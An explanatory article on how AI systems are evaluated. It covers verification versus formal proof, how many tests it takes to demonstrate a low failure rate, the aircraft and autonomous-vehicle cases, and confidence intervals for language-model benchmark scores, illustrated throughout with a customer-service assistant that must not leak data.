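# Statistical Evidence and Formal Proof in the Evaluation of AI Systems

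## What do testing, evaluation, verification and validation each establish?

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are the activities by which developers, buyers and regulators find out whether an AI system does what it should. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the four words together as one name for assessment as a whole. Some of the evidence is statistical, meaning that people run the system on a sample of inputs and infer from the results how it would behave on others. For some systems, the evidence also includes formal proof, in which people write a mathematical model of the system, define a precise property, and prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set.

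Suppose a telephone company puts a language model on its website to answer customers' questions. Software around the model fetches the logged-in customer's account, and the model writes the reply. The contract with the supplier contains the line "the assistant must never reveal another customer's data". As evidence that it never does, the supplier might offer 2,000 trial conversations without a leak, six months of logs from another client, a review of the code that controls access to the database or, in principle, a mathematical proof. A buyer could reasonably want all of these, but they do not support the same claim.

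### Four terms

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a future international standard, and was still only an outline on NIST's project page in July 2026. It contains a table that organizes the four terms. Evaluation is the broad term, covering any quantitative or qualitative determination of whether and how far a system meets documented criteria, as long as the evaluator follows a clear and documented method. The telephone company evaluates when it compares three suppliers' assistants, and so does an outside assessor who checks one of those assistants against a standard.

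Testing is one method of evaluation. NIST reserves the word for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that determines one or more measurable characteristics: feed the assistant 2,000 prepared conversations and count the replies that contain another customer's data. Interviews with call-centre staff can belong to an evaluation too, but they are not testing in this sense. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of "test data", meaning inputs that they kept out of training. NIST regards that overlap as harmless.)

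Verification and validation are both evaluations, but with different goals. Verification checks whether a system meets the specifications it was built to. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing that use and the organisation behind it. A verifier can work from a list of requirements without knowing either. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, gives the older formula that verification concerns whether the system was built right and validation whether it is the correct system for its use.

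A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the supplier delivers an assistant that refuses every question about any account. It passes verification against the line in the contract because it reveals nobody's data, but it fails validation because it doesn't help a customer who asks why her bill went up.

Testing is a method that can serve either goal. Verification is one of those goals, so a supplier who says only "we verified it" has not said how. The definitions may still change. In August 2026, NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for building assessments, and requested comments on how to define all four terms.

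### Two meanings of "verification"

NIST credits its definition of verification to ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has adapted the ISO 9000 entry for its own dictionary, and IEC's *verification* (2024) reads: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The evidence, according to a note, can come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. "Objective evidence" is just as roomy. In the ISO 9000 text that the European Union Agency for Railways' *Objective evidence* reproduces, it means data supporting the existence or truth of something, which people may obtain by observation, measurement, test or other means. (Both entries draw on the 2015 edition. ISO's *Quality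 management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modifies some of its definitions.)

So in this usage people can verify by any method that yields evidence, and the word does not imply certainty. Metrologists, who study measurement, define it in nearly the same way. According to a note in *2.44 verification*, from the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), measurement uncertainty should be considered where it applies. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *verification* limits the word to claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, so it would cover an audit of last year's chat logs but not a forecast about next year's.

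Computer scientists often use "verification" in a much narrower sense, to mean formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. At least one standard appears to do the same. The glossary of the software-tool vendor Squoring lists "Formal proof of program correctness" as a definition of "verification", with the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 as its source, alongside several definitions similar to the one in ISO 9000.

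NIST's 2025 outline uses both senses of "verification". Verification is one of the four activities that the planned standard is meant to support, but NIST also writes that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable". These statements are consistent because verification does not always require formal proof. The telephone company's supplier, for example, can verify its assistant against the contract with tests, log reviews and code inspection. But a buyer who reads "verified" in the brochure as "proved" has drawn a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

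### What the requirement covers

Verification of either sort needs a specification, a precise statement of the property and of the inputs for which it should hold. The contract's line is not yet precise enough. It leaves unclear whether the assistant reveals another customer's data if it mentions that two other households in the street have reported the same fault, answers a husband's question about his wife's number on a joint account, or makes up a phone number that happens to belong to somebody.

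The supplier could instead specify that no reply contains a name, address, phone number or account number stored under any account except the one logged in. A program can check this, but it will miss the remark about the neighbours. It will also flag every reply that greets a customer called Smith by name, because other Smiths have accounts too.

Repairing such rules is slow, and for some properties it may never be finished. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, describes definitions of safety ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". Formal verification suits the speed limit, but according to the report it often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically cannot be expressed as a formula that a proof could work on. NIST also expects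 that some objectives will be hard to translate into testable criteria. It warns against specifications that cover too little of the system, because if an organisation defines security as a property of the model alone, its findings leave out the infrastructure. In the telephone company's case, a faulty cache could show one customer another's bill without involving the model.

A specification fixes which inputs count, but not how often each occurs. That frequency is part of the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Most of the telephone company's traffic will concern bills and broken routers. A few people will try to get a former partner's address, and some of those will write a script to try a thousand phrasings. The profile shifts after a price rise, and the hostile part of it also shifts in response to the assistant, because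 attackers repeat what works. Trial conversations written by the supplier's staff have a different distribution. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, describes how hard it is to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

### What a language model computes

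A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each consisting of simple arithmetic steps. In the simplest kind of layer, the computer multiplies the incoming list h by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple function σ to each entry, giving σ(Wh + b). A common choice of σ replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers in W and b are the network's parameters. A training program starts them at random values and adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's error on examples. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. Their developers can see every parameter but cannot tell from reading them what the network will do with a given input.

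A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Its layers also include a step called attention, which lets the numbers for one token depend on those for the others in the text. For any text so far, the network produces a score zᵢ for each token i that might come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

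pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next.

The operator sets the temperature, T. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at T = 1, and about 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%.

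This is why the same prompt can give different replies. One unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the reply. Even at temperature zero, some variation can remain, because hardware rounds numbers and may add them in a different order from one run to the next. A prompt may therefore pass on one run and fail on another. If a prompt leads to a leak in 1% of runs, a tester who tries it once will miss the leak 99% of the time.

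The assistant on the website includes the model, the company's standing instructions, the database lookup and any filters. Changing any of these or the parameters creates a new version, and old evidence may not apply to it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that there are more sources of variance each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several interacting agents.

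### Three kinds of claim

Let x be everything that goes into a reply (the conversation so far and the account data the software fetched), r the random draws, and f(x, r) the reply. Let φ be the property in the specification, here that the reply contains no other customer's data. A failure is a reply for which φ is false. Someone who vouches for the assistant may be claiming any of the following.

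1. Observed rate: in n trials there were k failures, a rate of k/n.
2. Probabilistic guarantee: if x comes from the distribution D, then Pr[f(x, r) fails] ≤ p, with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Worst-case guarantee: for all x in X, and for every r, φ holds of f(x, r).

The supplier's test found no leaks in 2,000 conversations, an observed rate of 0/2,000. This is an accurate record of what happened if whoever or whatever checked the replies recognised a leak when there was one. That checking is not trivial. *Science of Safe AI* lists the manual effort of labelling test data among the standing problems of testing, along with the lack of good measures of coverage and doubtful relevance to real deployment. The record by itself implies nothing about conversation 2,001. If the testers typed polite questions about bills, it is little evidence of how the system would respond to the man with the script.

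To derive a probabilistic guarantee from the record, the supplier must assume that the trials are independent draws from D, that D matches the operational profile, and that the version tested is the version in service. The confidence level then describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular assistant is safe. With δ = 0.05, a supplier who repeated the test many times with fresh samples would get a true bound at least 95% of the time.

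Suppose the supplier establishes p = 1/10,000, and the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day. The guarantee still allows an average of five leaks a day. It is also an average over D, so the failures may all occur in one kind of conversation. If one conversation in a thousand comes from a caller pretending to be a relative, the assistant could leak information in a tenth of those conversations and still meet the bound. Such guarantees may miss rare events, as *Science of Safe AI* points out, and they are brittle when the distribution of inputs shifts.

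A worst-case guarantee does not depend on the distribution D. If φ holds throughout X, the probability of failure is zero under every distribution on X, however the man with the script phrases his request. A single leak found in testing refutes such a guarantee, but testing can establish one only if the testers can try every case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 8,000 tokens. A proof, if one can be found, covers the whole set at once.

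The proof doesn't establish anything beyond its statement. It doesn't cover inputs outside X, such as a photograph of a bill when X contains only text, or the remark about the neighbours if φ checks only for stored names and numbers. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the system, which may differ from the software on the server.

A language model's softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the whole vocabulary can in principle produce any text, including somebody else's phone number. The claim "for every r" is therefore false of the model alone, whatever its parameters. It can become true only if the program cuts off unlikely tokens or other software controls what reaches the customer.

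The word "never" in the contract makes the line a worst-case claim, but the supplier has offered an observed rate as evidence. More trial conversations will not prove the claim. The two sides could instead rewrite the line as a claim that evidence can support. They could narrow it to a property that can be proved, such as "the software never fetches a record from an account other than the one logged in". Or they could replace "never" with a maximum tolerable rate of leaks in the kinds of conversations customers actually have. The supplier would then need to know how many trials it takes to show a rate that low.

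## How low a failure rate can ordinary testing demonstrate?

The supplier's 2,000 trial conversations contained no leak, but the true leak rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, each conversation would pass with probability 0.99, and all 2,000 would pass with probability 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion, so the buyer can dismiss a rate of 1%. But an assistant with a leak rate of 0.01% would get through 2,000 conversations without a leak 82% of the time, so a rate that low remains plausible.

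In general, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, statisticians rule out every value that would have made a clean record less likely than some small δ, usually 0.05. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

The confidence level is 1 − δ, here 95%. For large n, the limit is close to −ln(δ)/n, which is about 3/n because ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

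For the telephone company, 3/2,000 is 0.15%. At 50,000 conversations a day, the clean test cannot exclude 75 leaks a day.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of tests needed to demonstrate a target failure rate. The next part explains the last column, which allows for one failure.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
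|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap, but every tenfold cut in the rate takes ten times as many tests.

The system must also be much better than the target to be likely to pass. An assistant that leaks in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a leak. One that leaks in 1 in 3,000 meets the target but still fails the test 63% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate must be about 1 in 28,000.

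### When a test fails

Suppose one of the 2,000 conversations did contain a leak. The observed rate is 0.05%, and the upper limit is now the value of p at which the probability of seeing no leak or one leak is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is 0.24%, up from 0.15%. For k failures, the left-hand side becomes the binomial probability of k or fewer.

A buyer needs only an upper limit to decide whether the assistant is good enough. Anyone who wants a range can also find a lower limit, the value of p at which k or more failures would be just as unlikely. They allow 2.5% for error at each end to keep the overall confidence at 95%. The result is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For one leak in 2,000, the interval runs from about 0.0013% to 0.28%.

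Statisticians call this interval exact because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The more common textbook method approximates that distribution with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few failures. If the assistant passes all 2,000 tests, the textbook method gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant can never fail. The exact interval is conservative because failures come in whole numbers, so it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and usually more.

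The supplier has to decide the number of tests before starting. If it keeps adding conversations until the limit looks good enough, it gives itself several chances to succeed by luck, and the stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

### What the limit assumes

The formula requires the tests to be independent. Suppose the supplier's staff wrote 100 scenarios and a program rephrased each of them 20 times. If all 20 versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the 2,000 conversations provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and 100 passes can only put an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate.

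The calculated limit also assumes that whoever judges the replies recognises every failure. If the checking program catches only half of the leaks, the true upper limit on the leak rate after a clean test is 0.3%, twice the calculated one.

The system must not change during the test or after it, so a supplier that repairs a leak should not credit the new version with the 1,999 conversations that went well. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a repair may introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure.

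Finally, the test inputs must come from the operational profile. If one caller in a thousand is an impostor, a fair sample of 2,000 conversations contains about two impostors, and passing both tests is compatible with a leak rate as high as 78% among impostors. The limit of 0.15% therefore holds only for that mix of callers. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

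The rest of this section treats all these assumptions as true and leaves aside how often they fail in practice. Even then, ordinary testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates.

### Failure rates for aircraft

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, the same rule as before with hours in place of tests. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, which is about 34,000 years for one unit or 34 years for a thousand units running at the same time.

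Aircraft builders have reason to want failure rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one unit would expect to wait over a million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years. Most of the paper deals with ways around this problem.

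Tests can sometimes run faster than real use. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. The telephone company's assistant is easier to test quickly because the supplier can run many conversations at once, and 3 million tests are only 60 days of the assistant's normal traffic. But a person or a program has to judge every reply, and Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an answer is correct can make a test take longer than real use.

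Another proposal is to use a "reliability growth model" to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers find and remove faults. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% during debugging. According to the model, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough for the ten-hour flight, and finding the last of these alone would take some 340,000 years of testing. Frequent faults turn up early, so those that remain are rare and take longer to find. In the test records of a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini present, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

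The designers could instead have three teams write the same program separately and take the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But separately written versions may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. To learn how often versions fail together, a tester has to measure it directly, which again means demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing.

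### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

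That assumes a perfect record and would show only that the cars match the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. More frequent events require less driving, so a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles to demonstrate for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

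Ten years later, there is much more driving data. Google's project is now the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its own analysis, Waymo had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

Demonstrating an 80% reduction takes far fewer miles than demonstrating Kalra and Paddock's 20%. By the exact method, and with their benchmark for injuries, under 10 million miles give a good chance of doing so. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises published research that fits this estimate. Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million Waymo miles. With 56.7 million, they could compare eleven types of crash separately.

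An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is roughly 64 crashes where the human rate would have produced 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The researchers had to decide which crashes to count, because operators must report bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that they judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles to be ones a person would normally take to the police. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin,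 where the sample was small.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that unnamed critics object to the average human benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

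A low death rate remains hard to demonstrate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Their benchmark also covers every kind of US road, whereas Waymo's miles come from particular cities. Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers in traffic, so the evidence could not have helped anyone decide whether to deploy the first driverless taxi. If the software changed during that time, the miles also cover several versions.

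### Evidence from before the test

All these calculations use only the test record. In practice, an assessor usually also knows who built the system, how they built it and how similar products have fared. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers at City, University of London who revisited the RAND calculation, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for ignoring such knowledge. It argues that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives a mile. The author would rather ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

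In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses existing beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it by giving more weight to the rates that make the test results more likely. The updated distribution gives the probability that this particular system is good enough, which a confidence level does not.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without failure, the assessor should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure should therefore be given an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and one would need 10⁹ hours without failure to be given an even chance of surviving another 10⁹.

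In the simplest version of their model, prior evidence replaces t₀ with b + t₀, where b measures the strength of the assessor's prior belief. She is in effect crediting the system with b failure-free hours that nobody has observed. Suppose she wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, and has time to test it for a thousand. Then b must be 999,000, so her prior belief supplies nearly all the support for the conclusion and the test supplies a thousandth.

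A good track record does not easily justify such a strong belief. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of its last ten projects, and the assessor had no earlier view of the method, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next project will succeed. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't, and the calculation holds only if the new product resembles the old ones.

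Another difficulty is that a prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people have beliefs that detailed. Two assessors might agree on everything they could defend in public and still choose different priors. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the calculation uses the prior that is least favourable to the system among those consistent with these beliefs.

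Suppose the telephone company wants to be 95% sure that the leak rate is at most b = 1/1,000. From the design of the access controls, its assessor is willing to say that the rate is at most ε = 1/10,000 with probability θ, and nothing more. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the assistant is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is at most b is at least

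θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If θ is 90%, she needs 830 conversations without a failure, compared with 3,000 if she uses no prior. She needs 3,270 if θ is 50% and 5,710 if it is 10%. A cautious prior can therefore require more tests than no prior. The number required varies about sevenfold depending on θ, which is a judgement that the tests do not check.

She also needs some confidence that the failure rate is below the target. If she can say only that the rate is at most 1/1,000 with probability θ, then ε equals b, the powers cancel, and the answer is still θ after any number of clean tests. This happens because, in the worst case, the assistant's failure rate is either at the target or just above it, and she couldn't distinguish the two with any amount of testing.

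For a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ needs about 9,500 years of testing instead of 34,000. If she has only one year for testing, she must be almost 95% sure before it starts.

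## What does a benchmark score allow one to conclude?

Most published test results for language models are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Suppose the telephone company's supplier reports that the model behind its assistant scored 80% on a customer-service benchmark of 500 questions. The score is an observed rate of 400 correct answers out of 500. The buyer wants to know what it implies about the model's performance on questions that aren't in the benchmark.

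### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that such a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on exactly these 500 questions. Generalized accuracy treats the 500 as a sample and is the model's expected performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. The buyer needs the generalized figure because the telephone company's customers will ask their own questions.

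Even benchmark accuracy is uncertain, because the model draws its replies at random. Let pᵢ be the probability that it answers question i correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the 500 questions, but a single run gives only one right or wrong answer per question. Repeating the run many times removes most of this uncertainty, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because a different 500 questions might have been easier or harder.

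With n questions and K runs of each, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

benchmark accuracy: √(W/(nK))

generalized accuracy: √(B/n + W/(nK))

W is the average over questions of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between runs of question i, and B is the variance of pᵢ between questions. In a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score.

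Suppose the supplier's model always gets 350 of the questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, W is 0.05 and B is 0.11.

| Runs of each question | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.0 points | ±3.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.6 points | ±3.0 points |
| Very many | ±0 | ±2.9 points |

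Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the marks by √n, which gives ±3.5 points here. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, that interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The choice between the two measures can change the result of a comparison, since two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

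That population consists of questions similar to those in the benchmark, which need not resemble the operational profile.

### Estimating how hard the questions are

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the probability pᵢⱼ that model j answers question i correctly satisfies

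log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ + bᵢ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds can take any value, so the probability stays between 0 and 1 whatever the sum on the right. θⱼ is the language model's ability, and bᵢ is the question's easiness, which the statistician treats as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Asking each question several times helps to distinguish a hard question from an unlucky answer.

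A model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of answering a typical question correctly, where b is zero. Its chance is 50% on a hard question with b = −2 and 98% on an easy one with b = 2. The statistician averages these chances over the whole bell curve of b to get generalized accuracy. If the standard deviation of b is 2, the average is about 78%, which is below 88% because hard questions lower the model's chance more than easy ones raise it.

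Keller and colleagues ran 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averaging, and its intervals were narrower. This added precision depends on additional assumptions. One assumption in the simple form above is that a question that is harder than average for one language model is harder by the same amount for all of them. Some of these assumptions can be checked against the data, but NIST claims the advantage only for a mixed model that is "well specified".

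The fitted values of b show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Humans and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for humans.

Evaluators can also use the mixed model to split the variance in the results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but their performance varied more between penguin questions. A list of failed questions would therefore be more useful for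 repairing failures in the penguin task.

### Questions that resemble each other

The interval of ±3.5 points assumes that the 500 questions are independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. If the benchmark instead consists of 100 customer stories with five questions about each, the results for questions about the same story will tend to agree, though not completely, as with the supplier's rephrased scenarios.

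Survey statisticians have long corrected for this with the design effect. If each group contains m questions and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The interval widens by √2.2, from ±3.5 to about ±5.2 points, as if the benchmark had only 227 independent questions.

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought this kind of correction to language models, at a time when evaluators usually just declared the model with the highest number the best. He recommended clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the results themselves:

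SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ȳ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error if the model got both right or both wrong, and subtracts from it otherwise.

The correlation between results on problems from the same source differs greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 for one small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school maths templates into many problems. For programming tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, it was typically only about 0.04. With 100 maths problems drawn from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard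 deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the right value just 51% of the time.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried resampling whole groups from the test results, an approach closely related to Miller's. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% of the time with two code repositories. With a single repository they never did, since one group provides no information about how groups differ. When he instead estimated ρ from a separate pilot or from earlier systems' results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time.

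### Very small benchmarks

Many newer benchmarks are small because good questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts, which cost an estimated $2 million to annotate, and another of 75 machine-learning competitions. Even in a large benchmark, each score rests on a small number of questions when evaluators report subjects separately.

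The interval of 1.96 standard errors is based on the bell-curve approximation, which is poor when there are few results. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%, although no score can exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating tests with a known true accuracy and counting how often each type of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors also failed on small samples. For independent questions, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a simple Bayesian interval. For a score of 19 out of 20, both run from about 76% to 99%. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary.

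For grouped questions, only the Bayesian method reached the intended coverage at every sample size. This comparison favours it, because the data came from the prior distribution that the method assumed. When the data came from other priors, its coverage was generally still no worse than that of the usual interval.

They also recommend comparing two models question by question. Suppose a rival model scores 84% on the telephone company's 500-question benchmark. If the buyer has only the two totals, the difference is 4 ± 4.8 points and may be due to chance. But if the individual results show that only the rival got 30 of the questions right and only the supplier's model got another 10 right, the difference is 4 ± 2.5 points, because the questions that both models got right or both got wrong no longer add to the uncertainty.

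*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package for more complicated tests, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The framework extends the log-odds equation to nested data, such as repeated attempts at a task, tasks within a subject and subjects within a wider domain. It is meant partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

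HiBayES uses partial pooling, which estimates each group's result using data from the other groups as well. Suppose a model solves all three tasks in one category but only 40% of the tasks in similar categories. Partial pooling gives an estimate between 100%, which would rest on only three results, and 40%, which would ignore them. If the categories are similar enough for the shared average to count as much as ten extra tasks, four of them solved, a simplified calculation gives (3 + 4)/13, or 54%. In the full method, the weight given to the shared average depends on how much the categories vary.

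A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution for the true success rate, which is useful when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes worrying if it answers more than 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and ask whether anyone should treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. If a model answers 6 of 20 questions correctly, its observed rate is 30%, but under a uniform prior the probability that its true rate exceeds 25% is only 74%. With so few results, a different prior could noticeably change that probability.

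### Agents that fail on some days and not others

Two assistants can have the same accuracy but fail in different ways. Suppose one always handles 80% of the telephone company's tasks correctly and always fails on the other 20%, while another has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The company could have its staff handle the tasks that the first assistant fails, but it can't identify such tasks for the second, which has only a 33% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, uses this distinction to argue against reporting a single run.

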